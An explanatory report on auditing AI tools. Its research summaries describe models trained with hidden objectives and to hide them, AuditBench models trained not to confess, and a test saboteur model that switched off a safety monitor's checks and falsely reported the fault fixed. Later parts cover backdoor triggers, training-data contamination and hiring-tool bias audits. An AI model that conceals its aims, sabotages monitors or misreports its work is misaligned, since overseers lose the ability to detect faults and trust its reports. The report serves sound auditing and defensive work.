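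Goyal and colleagues' results are better evidence of how kinds of audit task differ than of exactly how much access each one needs. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny and used synthetic data, and the language models were lying on a benchmark. The researchers also trained every probe on correctly labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault doesn't have. They did not vary access to weights, training data, documentation or logs, so the study can't show how much any of those helps an auditor.

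### The blind auditing game

An earlier experiment at Anthropic did involve training data. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a game in which one group trained a model with a hidden objective and four teams tried to discover it.

The objective involved reward models, which developers use in training to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes more highly for containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. The group then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models instead of a list of habits. Finally, the group trained it not to reveal this aim when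 questioned.

The teams knew none of this. To succeed, they had to explain what caused an odd behaviour (ending poems with verses about the poem itself) and identify more than 90% of the related behaviours.

| Team | Access | Time until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 hours | 31 |
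| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 hours | 10 |
| 4 | Interface only | Not found in more than 14 hours | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents. These made up only one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million text sequences in the main training file, so nobody was likely to find them by browsing.

Team 1 used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features people can interpret. Each feature is illustrated by the training texts that activate it most strongly. The team entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features it activated. One of them led to the documents about reward models. Team 2 also found the documents through these features, after cataloguing the model's strange behaviors.

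Team 3 had the weights but only queried the model. It used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The team began replies with a supposed private note about what not to mention. Among hundreds of continuations, it noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study, which were good terms to search for in the training data. Just before running those searches, the team found the documents by searching for an invented name that appeared in several of them. Marks and colleagues regard this as an accident of how they generated the documents, but believe that the planned searches would have worked immediately.

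Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close, noticing for example that the model rated its own tendency to flatter at 8.5 out of 10, but it couldn't rule out simpler explanations, such as the developer having trained each odd habit directly. The training data would have helped to rule that out, because they contained no examples of some of the habits.

The task was possible in principle with an interface alone. When Marks and colleagues asked the model directly about the Oxford study, its response described the study and listed all 52 errors. Team 4 did not ask about the study because it never learned that the study existed.

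The training data may have made the difference. Team 3's route supports this, since it needed only the data and ordinary queries. A later check also supports it. Without using the audited model, Marks and colleagues used a small separate model to search the training file for text close in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and an invented document was the 20th closest match.

But the organisers did not design the game to isolate the effect of the data. Each team received either both the data and the weights or neither. There were only four teams, of different sizes, and Team 4 came from outside Anthropic. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, which the organisers split because a member in New York solved the game before most colleagues in California were awake.

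The biggest limitation is that documents in the training data described the very errors that the model exploited, which made the search much easier. A CV sorter that has learned from thousands of past hiring decisions to mark down career breaks may have no document in its training data that mentions career breaks as a problem, in which case reading the data would help far less.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a re-creation of the model with its datasets, so that other researchers could try their own auditing methods on it. Re-creating the model doesn't show whether four new teams would get the same results.

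### AuditBench: which tools help

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that such a game is difficult to repeat, because people can't play again once they know the answer and it is hard to recruit enough skilled auditors. Researchers have since turned to AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used such an agent to audit 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught half the models with documents describing the behaviour and half with conversations demonstrating it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. They report that before this training, models taught with documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts,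 and those taught with conversations in response to 9%. After the stricter of the two methods, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and change its system prompt. The researchers also gave it different sets of additional tools, and it made 16 attempts per model with each set. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. The table shows some of the results, each based on 896 attempts.

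| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

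The three most successful tools needed no access to activations. They make the model write text outside its usual role as an assistant, where its training to keep secrets may not apply. For example, one set of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with these models rarely revealed this. But when the agent had one of them write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent could then compare how the model treated different people. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with the weaker secrecy training.

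An employer can't easily use these methods through a staff account. Most workplace tools don't let users write the start of a reply or remove the chat format, so the 35.5% for ordinary chat is the closer comparison, though even that test included control of the system prompt. An auditor who wants to use these methods needs a more flexible interface to the base model. This is a modest request, since the developer would not have to reveal weights or activations.

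White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models taught with documents and given the weaker secrecy training, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stricter secrecy training. Making the model "more honest" did the most harm because the model then often reported faults it didn't have, which the agent wasted time investigating.

The helper mattered because the agent made poor use of its tools. When text completion was available without a helper, the agent never tried it in two-thirds of attempts. When prefilling, it often supplied words the audited model would probably have used anyway. It also struggled to interpret good evidence. For models that cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such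 problems may shrink as agents become more capable, and today's best models are much more capable than Haiku 4.5.

The average success rate was 22.2% on the models taught with conversations and given the stricter secrecy training, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditing method can therefore perform very well on one set of test models and be almost useless on another. Real faults may be even harder to find, because they can develop gradually from many influences rather than from a short, deliberate round of training.

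### The audit of deliberately sabotaging models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that tested a procedure Anthropic uses before releasing its models. The researchers prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and left the other two benign. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur switched off the monitor's checks and reported that the problem was fixed.

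An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 starting instructions. A human auditor who did not know which of the five models were saboteurs then had two hours to examine the results, and classified all five correctly. The auditor put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Five models are a small sample, and a person guessing would classify all five correctly once in 32 tries, or once in ten if they knew that three were saboteurs. The stronger evidence is that the auditor found several clear examples of sabotage by each saboteur. Among the benign models, the most notable case was a clearly false report by one model acting as a monitor, and the auditor could not substantiate any further examples of clear sabotage.

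Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always noted the sabotage, but that detail was lost when the agent combined thousands of summaries into a report and average scores. The benign models also behaved badly at times, which hid the difference. The human auditor succeeded by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An employer that receives an automated audit report should have someone read the worst individual cases.

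The audit was easier than the blind auditing game because nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide. One of them mentioned its secret goal in its written reasoning. The test conversations were also suited to exposing sabotage. In AuditBench, including summaries from Petri, the type of automated agent used in this audit, reduced success from 35.5% to 30.9%. Petri's standard instructions mostly give models opportunities for serious sabotage, but few of AuditBench's hidden behaviours involved any.

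### Where the experiments agree

Black-box access works well when the fault shows up in ordinary outputs and the auditor tries enough suitable inputs. That was true of the gap between groups, the more obvious behaviours in AuditBench and the undisguised sabotage. For such faults, an employer will usually gain more from adding realistic test cases than from inspecting the model's layers.

Black-box access is much weaker when someone has arranged the outputs to look normal. The probe that saw only falsified decisions did no better than chance, and Team 4 missed the hidden objective after more than 70 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar game with models that deliberately underperform in tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough there either.

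The experimental results seem to conflict on the value of access to a model's internals. Access to layers was decisive for detecting falsified answers, yet AuditBench's agent did best without it. This is probably because the auditors started with different knowledge. Goyal and colleagues trained their probes to recognise one fault, while the AuditBench agent had to work out what the fault was. Internals may therefore be more useful for confirming a specific suspicion than for an open-ended search. This would also explain why the lie detectors did so badly on lies they had not been trained on.

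The value of training data is less certain, because none of these experiments compared auditors who had the data with auditors who lacked them but had otherwise identical access. The blind auditing game suggests that the data can be extremely useful when they contain a written description of the problem, but it can't show how much they would help when the problem is spread across millions of ordinary examples.

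## What an audit cannot establish without the training data

Developers of the leading commercial models publish little about their training data. Without the data, an auditor can't determine whether a benchmark score reflects memorization, whose documents the developer used, or why a model treats one group worse than another. Very rare failures and hidden triggers are also hard to rule out, although the data would help less with these than one might expect.

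### Whether a high score reflects memory

A benchmark should measure how well a model answers questions it has not seen. If the questions and answers were in its training data, the model may recall them instead of working them out. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark. It will score 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%, and an auditor cannot tell from the score alone that 8 of those points come from memorisation and are of no use to an employer.

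This kind of contamination happens easily because many benchmarks consist of public material. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard test of programming ability, measures whether models can repair real faults in open-source software, and the original repairs are online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for contamination that relied on the models' responses. The check used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task, with 15 turns to vary the prompts. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash returned the precise rule for valid usernames that the repair had introduced.

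GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. Another clue was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the hidden tests required an option that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included a reference to when the software had gained that option.

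These checks show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found less contamination. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, so a less contaminated benchmark isn't necessarily a good one.

Auditors can also use statistical tests to look for subtler traces. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses the order of a benchmark's questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the benchmark should assign the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. If an auditor compares the published order with 99 random shuffles, it would have the highest probability of all 100 by chance only once in 100 tries. The paper found little evidence of widespread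 contamination in four models of the time. Despite "Black Box" in the paper's title, the test needs the probabilities a model assigns to text, which is grey-box access under Casper and colleagues' definitions. The test would also miss contamination if the developer had shuffled the questions before training.

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a test that needs only outputs. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether it predicts the next word, once with similar texts from the same collection in front and once without. Similar texts tend to help with unfamiliar material because they show the model its style and vocabulary. With memorised material, they tend to get in the way. The score is:

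contamination score = predictions the added texts spoiled ÷ predictions they changed

In one patent text from a model's training data, the added texts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 0.85 (11 of 13). In a 2025 patent text the model had not seen, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09 (1 of 11).

On 11 open models with known training data, the test separated seen from unseen collections with an AUROC of 0.95, though the unseen collections were newer, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The test was much less useful on five stronger models accessed through commercial interfaces. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected word only about 1% of the time. The results for the other three, from Moonshot and DeepSeek, were unclear. Better models also predict most text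 correctly with or without help, so fewer predictions change and the test has less to measure.

Other methods have done little better outside the laboratory. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three on 25 models and got the right answer in only 201 of 335 cases. In one experiment, a method marked both the training and test parts of four collections as seen by every model, although the models had trained on only one part. Developers could also hide the evidence by training a model further. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that detectors' performance fell towards chance after such training.

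An employer can largely avoid the problem by writing its own test questions and keeping them private. A developer can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet, so a good score on them can't come from remembered answers. OpenAI also favours privately written tests, although they cost more. Every test sends the questions to the vendor's servers, so the vendor could later train on them. That is one reason for a contract term against such training, and an auditor who retests each year should replace some of the questions.

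Memorization can also mislead an auditor when the employer's policies are public. An assistant with a broken document search might still give the right leave allowance because the base model memorized it. To check this, the auditor can change the allowance from 25 days to 27 in the test copy of the policy. If the assistant still answers 25, it isn't using the document.

### Whose documents the developer used

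An employer may want to know whether its confidential reports, its staff's personal data or copyrighted books were used to train a model. Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that this could work on classification models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of the datasets came from hospital discharges, so learning that someone's record was included would reveal that the person had been in hospital.

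The usual sign that a language model was trained on a text is that it assigns the text slightly higher probabilities. But some text is easy to predict even without training on it, so stronger methods compare the model's probabilities with those of a reference model that was not trained on the text.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that five methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data barely beat guessing on models with up to 12 billion parameters. One reason is that developers use enormous training collections and usually train on each text only about once, so each text has little effect on the model. Another is that membership is not clear-cut, because texts outside the training data can share wording with texts in it. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles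 outside the training data also appeared somewhere in it.

To test whether better methods could overcome this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models for one of the strongest attacks. Its AUROC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. With a small model, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the model saw half the text twice instead of all of it once.

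A method for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data may seem accurate only because the known training texts are old and the unseen ones are new, so that it is really detecting age. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched the two groups closely and tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The best methods had an average score of 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the groups shifted some scores by as much as 0.42.

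*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment. The researchers repeated the last part of the main training of a small OLMo 2 model, for which the Allen Institute for AI had published the data and the means to reconstruct their order. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert in place of some of the original data. They compared their model with the institute's own, which had trained on the same data apart from these replacements.

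No outside auditor of a commercial model would have such a good reference. Even with it, the AUROC was only 0.77 for documents the model had seen once. The basic method caught 3.8% of them when it allowed false alarms on 1% of unseen documents, and the best refinement caught 31.4%. If an employer used the basic method to check 1,000 confidential documents, of which the developer had used 100, the method would flag about 4 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, so most of the flagged documents would be ones the developer had not used.

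Training on a whole collection of documents is easier to detect. In the same experiment, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. This result supports *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024), which argues that the technique works on language models only when auditors pool many documents. An employer with hundreds of leaked reports might therefore be able to detect whether a model had trained on them, but it would also need similar reports that the developer never had, and a close reference model. When the reference was an earlier published version of the model, the number of pairs needed rose to 87, and most commercial developers publish no such version.

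Even a strong test result may not prove that a model was trained on a particular document. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out that an accuser has to show how rarely the test gives a false alarm. This requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the document, and an outsider can't retrain a commercial model to find out.

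They recommend planting evidence in advance. For example, an employer could add a random nine-digit code to a confidential document before sharing it. Later, it could measure how probable a new model finds the real code compared with the other possible codes. Because chance selected the code, a model that never saw it has no reason to favour it. The probability that it ranks among the top *k* of *N* codes is therefore at most:

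*k* ÷ *N*

The probability that a code would rank in the top 1,000 of a billion by chance is at most one in a million. To compute the ranking, the employer would need access to the model's probabilities. A poor ranking wouldn't clear the developer, because the model might have seen the code without retaining it. The method also can't help with documents that have already leaked. For those, the best evidence would be a long passage that the model reproduces word for word, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

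An auditor who has the training data can search it for a text instead of guessing whether the model was trained on it. Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes (about nine trillion bytes) of OLMo 2's training data for shared passages of at least 40 words. They found matches for 156 documents that they had planned to use as unseen text, and removed them. Such a search can still miss short extracts and paraphrases, but it is much more conclusive than any test of the model's behaviour.

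### Rare failures

The limit of about 3 ÷ n given earlier for simulated attacks applies to any kind of failure that an auditor has tested for and not found. To derive it, suppose a tool fails on a proportion p of all uses and an auditor tests n uses chosen at random. Each test succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the auditor sets this chance at 5%:

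(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Tests, all without failure | Failure rate still compatible with the result | Failures that rate would cause in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true rate may be zero. They hold only if the tests are independent and resemble real use.

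Training data would not change this arithmetic, but they could show an auditor where to look, as the ages of the faces did for the photo booth. Without them, the auditor has to rely on knowledge of the job and can target only the subjects that somebody thinks of. If one HR question in 1,000 concerns redundancy during parental leave, a random sample of 300 questions has a 74% chance of including none. If the auditor instead tests 300 different questions on that subject and finds no errors, the limit for the subject falls to 1%, or one error in 100,000 questions overall.

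### Hidden triggers

Random testing is even weaker when someone has deliberately hidden the failure. A CV sorter might, for example, give top marks to any CV containing a particular string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so an auditor who tried a million at random would have roughly one chance in 200,000 of finding it. A sample of real CVs would almost certainly not contain it. The sorter could therefore pass every test of bias and accuracy while anyone who knew the string sold it to applicants.

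*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that there are triggers no auditor with realistic computing power can find. It gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly design the model so that tiny changes to an application, such as in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantee approval.

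The paper contains two main results, with different assumptions.

| | Triggers in any classifier | Triggers in two simple kinds of classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor has | Black-box access | The weights and the training data |
| What the attacker does | Adds a hidden check for a digital signature | Tampers with the random numbers used in training |
| What the proof assumes | Nobody can forge the signatures | Certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice |
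| Result | The auditor can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original | The auditor can't tell the altered model from an honest one |

A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the first result, the altered model behaves normally unless an input carries a valid signature, so finding a trigger would require forging one. The theorem does not rule out detection by an auditor who can examine the weights, because the signature check might be visible there.

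The second result goes further, suggesting that even full access may not be enough to rule out a backdoor. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, so inspecting the data would reveal nothing wrong. However, the proof covers only a method called random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer, both far simpler than a language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) also notes that the result applies only to very specific algorithms, and proposes ways to plant triggers in other models, including language models.

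*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a more encouraging result about triggers that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. A training procedure that teaches a model to recognise a trigger is also a way to learn the trigger, so a defender with full access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and reconstruct the rule for recognising the trigger. This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker works through random numbers or changes the model directly. The result offers little help before deployment, because an auditor who doesn't know whether a trigger exists has no examples of it.

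These theorems show that an attacker could plant a hidden trigger, but they don't measure how often this happens. Most employers have more reason to worry about ordinary errors and prompt injection. But an audit report should never state that a model has no hidden triggers, even if the auditor had the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss some defences that don't require finding the trigger. A trainer could prove that it had followed the agreed procedure with properly random numbers, though this takes much more computing. Adding random noise to inputs can disable a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. Further training may not remove the trigger. As with prompt injection, an employer's simplest defence is to limit what the tool can do.

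### Where a disparity comes from and whether a repair will last

If a paired-input test shows that a CV sorter marks down applicants with career breaks, the auditor has proved the disparity but not its cause. The base model may have learned it from old hiring decisions, or later training may have introduced it. The vendor might have instructed the tool to favour "continuous experience", or the employer's pass mark might magnify the effect of a small difference in scores.

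An employer can narrow down the cause of the gap by changing one layer at a time. The auditor runs the same pairs through the configured tool, then without the employer's instructions, and finally through the base model's public interface with a neutral prompt. If the gap disappears without the employer's instructions, those instructions are at least part of the cause. If it remains in the base model, the employer can investigate no further.

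Training data would help auditors identify possible problems in a model, but often wouldn't be enough to confirm them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that developers can train very different models on the same data, depending on the model's design and the training method. Data full of biased decisions therefore give auditors a reason to test a model but don't prove that it is biased, and balanced data don't prove that it is fair.

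The strongest proof would come from changing the data and retraining the model, as Banaei and colleagues did, but their results show that causes can be hard to separate even then. Inserting a research paper made it more predictable to the model, as expected. Papers from the same source that they had not inserted also became more predictable, and by a larger amount, probably because the model had learned from similar ones. If a CV sorter learned to penalise career breaks in this way, from many similar documents, no single document would be responsible.

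Not knowing the cause makes it harder to judge a repair. If the vendor adds an instruction to ignore career breaks and the gap disappears from the test, the auditor has evidence only that the instruction works on those CVs with that version of the model. The underlying pattern may remain and reappear when an applicant writes "raising my children" instead of "career break", much as hiding names did little in Gaebler and colleagues' study.

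The auditor should retest a repair with wordings the vendor has not seen, and again after each update. If the vendor retrained the model, it should say what it changed so that the auditor can test related cases. A repair that passes these tests may still fail later, but they give the employer better evidence than repeating the original test would.

### What does not depend on the training data

An employer can still answer its most practical questions without the training data, because they are about what the tool does, not why it does it. If a tool gave wrong answers to 12 of 200 randomly chosen HR questions, that result and its confidence interval are valid whatever the developer trained the model on. The same is true of a difference in how the tool treats matched CVs, the success rate of simulated attacks, and a check on which folders an assistant can open.

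For these purposes, outputs are better evidence than training data, because an auditor who had read every training document would still have to run the tests.

### Whether open data would be enough

Developers can reasonably object that nobody could inspect all the data anyway. OLMo 2's main training run alone used four trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At about three words for every four tokens, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 23,000 years to read it all. Open data also wouldn't let an auditor rule out the triggers described by Goldwasser and colleagues, or identify which documents caused a disparity.

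An auditor with access to the training data doesn't need to read all of it. Software can search for a benchmark question, a client's name or a confidential report, and in the blind auditing game, searches led teams to documents that made up a tiny fraction of the data. The size of the data is a bigger obstacle when the auditor doesn't know what to look for than when the question is whether the developer used a particular text. Access would therefore help most with contamination and provenance, less with causes and rare failures, and least with hidden triggers.

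Developers can give auditors access to training data without publishing it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that privacy-preserving tools could also give outside evaluators secure access to training datasets. Until such tools are ready for routine use, an auditor could send the developer a list of passages to search for in the data. The answer would be useful, but the auditor would have to trust that the search was complete.

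### What the EU's public summaries add

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets, describe licensed and other private data in broad terms, and state whether they used data from their own users or text generated by other models. They also list the web domains that supplied the most material, which for large developers means the top 10%.

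A training data summary can confirm that a developer used a well-known dataset or collected text from a large news site, but not whether it used a particular article. A site's absence from the summary is also weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. If a developer collected text from ten million domains, the summary would leave nine million unnamed, and a small company's website would probably be among them.

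The summaries are also too coarse to show whether a benchmark question was in the training data, and an auditor can't use them to explain a disparity or find a hidden trigger. They describe the base model, so an employer still has to ask the vendor about any further training the vendor did for its own product.

A developer's summary of its training data is mainly useful for deciding what to ask and test. If the developer reports using data from its own users, the employer can ask whether that includes data from business customers and how to opt out. If nearly all the listed websites are in English, an employer with Polish-speaking staff has a good reason to test the tool in Polish.

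## Whether audit results hold once a tool is in use

A tool can do well in an audit and still treat groups unequally once it is in use. The clearest example is non-generative hiring software from the company pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the software measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, compared each applicant's play with that of people already in the job, and returned "recommend" or "do not recommend".

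In 2021 outside researchers published an audit, funded by pymetrics, of seven of the company's models. They found that pymetrics had constrained all seven during training to avoid adverse impact, meaning a much lower selection rate for one group than for another. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines what the software did with real applicants.

### Pooled and job-by-job results

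Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. pymetrics supplied the data but had no right to edit, restrict or veto the research.

Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants' applications and 58.3% of White applicants', an impact ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached a similar result with pooled data. But US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

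| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with enough data | Share with adverse impact | Share after correction for many tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction removes most of the adverse impact findings for Hispanic and White applicants, but 82 positions still show adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications.

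Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains how pooling hides this with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio | Group that does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
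| Warehouse | 700 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.86 | White |
| Finance | 300 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.60 | Black |
| Both | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,100 of 2,000 | 0.91 | Black |

Pooling results across jobs can mislead even when the tool disadvantages the same group in every job. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of White and 60% of Black applicants for an easy job, and 20% and 15% for a hard one. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.75 for both jobs. If 900 of 1,000 Black applicants apply for the easy job, while White applicants split evenly between the two, the pooled rates are 55.5% for Black applicants and 50% for White applicants, so the tool appears to favour Black applicants even though it recommends them at a lower rate for each job.

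The 2021 audit and the later study don't contradict each other, because the auditors inspected seven models and the later records involved 555. A constraint that works on training data may also fail with the people who apply for a particular job, though the study can't show whether that happened here.

Field records like these show what a tool did at a scale no test can match, but not whether it was right. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, and they didn't know whom the employers eventually hired. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. About 62% of applicants hadn't reported belonging to any of the four groups, so the study probably missed some affected positions.

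The arithmetic carries over to generative tools, but the percentages don't, because a game is very different from a CV. A generative CV sorter reads a new job description for every vacancy, so it may assess applicants quite differently from one job to the next. An employer should therefore ask for results by job as well as overall.

Many jobs attract too few applicants for a reliable comparison of selection rates. If a tool selects 15 of 30 people from one group, the gap is statistically significant only if it selects 7 or fewer of 30 from the other, a ratio of selection rates below 0.5. Combining similar jobs gives larger numbers but can hide adverse impact in individual jobs. In the pymetrics data, combining positions by occupation hid nearly all of it. When a vacancy has few applicants, the employer will learn more from a paired-input test with that job's own description than from the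 applicants' results.

The records also show that, among people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4% all ten times, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In the data from Kline and colleagues' experiment with 108 large companies, repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce. Some of the people pymetrics always rejected may have been poor candidates. But generative tools from different vendors often share a base model, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research suggesting that shared components can make separate tools reject the same people. An employer's own audit won't detect repeated rejections across employers, because it covers only that employer's applicants.

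### What New York's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

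The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, plus the number of people whose details are unknown. If the tool gives scores, the auditor reports what share of each group scored above the median. The law doesn't require any test of age or disability bias, accuracy or security. It also doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

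The median score is a poor substitute for the employer's real pass mark. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The women's pass rate divided by the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates, which is what matters to applicants, is 0.33.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want to abolish this exception because it mostly removes small Indigenous and mixed-race groups. They work for Eticas, which sells auditing software. Their objection is reasonable, although a ratio based on five people would be very unreliable. Publishing the raw counts would at least let readers see who is missing.

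### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched for information from 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The search can't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool "substantially assists" their decisions, and two employers using the same product can reach different answers. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have completed an audit and kept it private. The paper takes its title from this uncertainty. Some people nevertheless now cite the 5% as a share of "covered employers", although nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

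Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audit reports and had found 44 by November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). These reports contained 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Of the audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

That seems to conflict with the earlier reports, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, but the two studies used different samples and counted different things. If one of an audit's 20 ratios is below 0.8, 95% of its ratios pass, but it still counts as an audit with a low ratio. Employers with bad results also have good reason not to publish them, so neither figure shows how common low ratios are among all the tools in use.

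It is often unclear whether a published audit describes the employer's own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some of these data came from a random number generator, so those audits provide no evidence about the tool. The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to contain results from the same analyses. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's worked example seems to merge different jobs and employers, which is what hid the problem at pymetrics.

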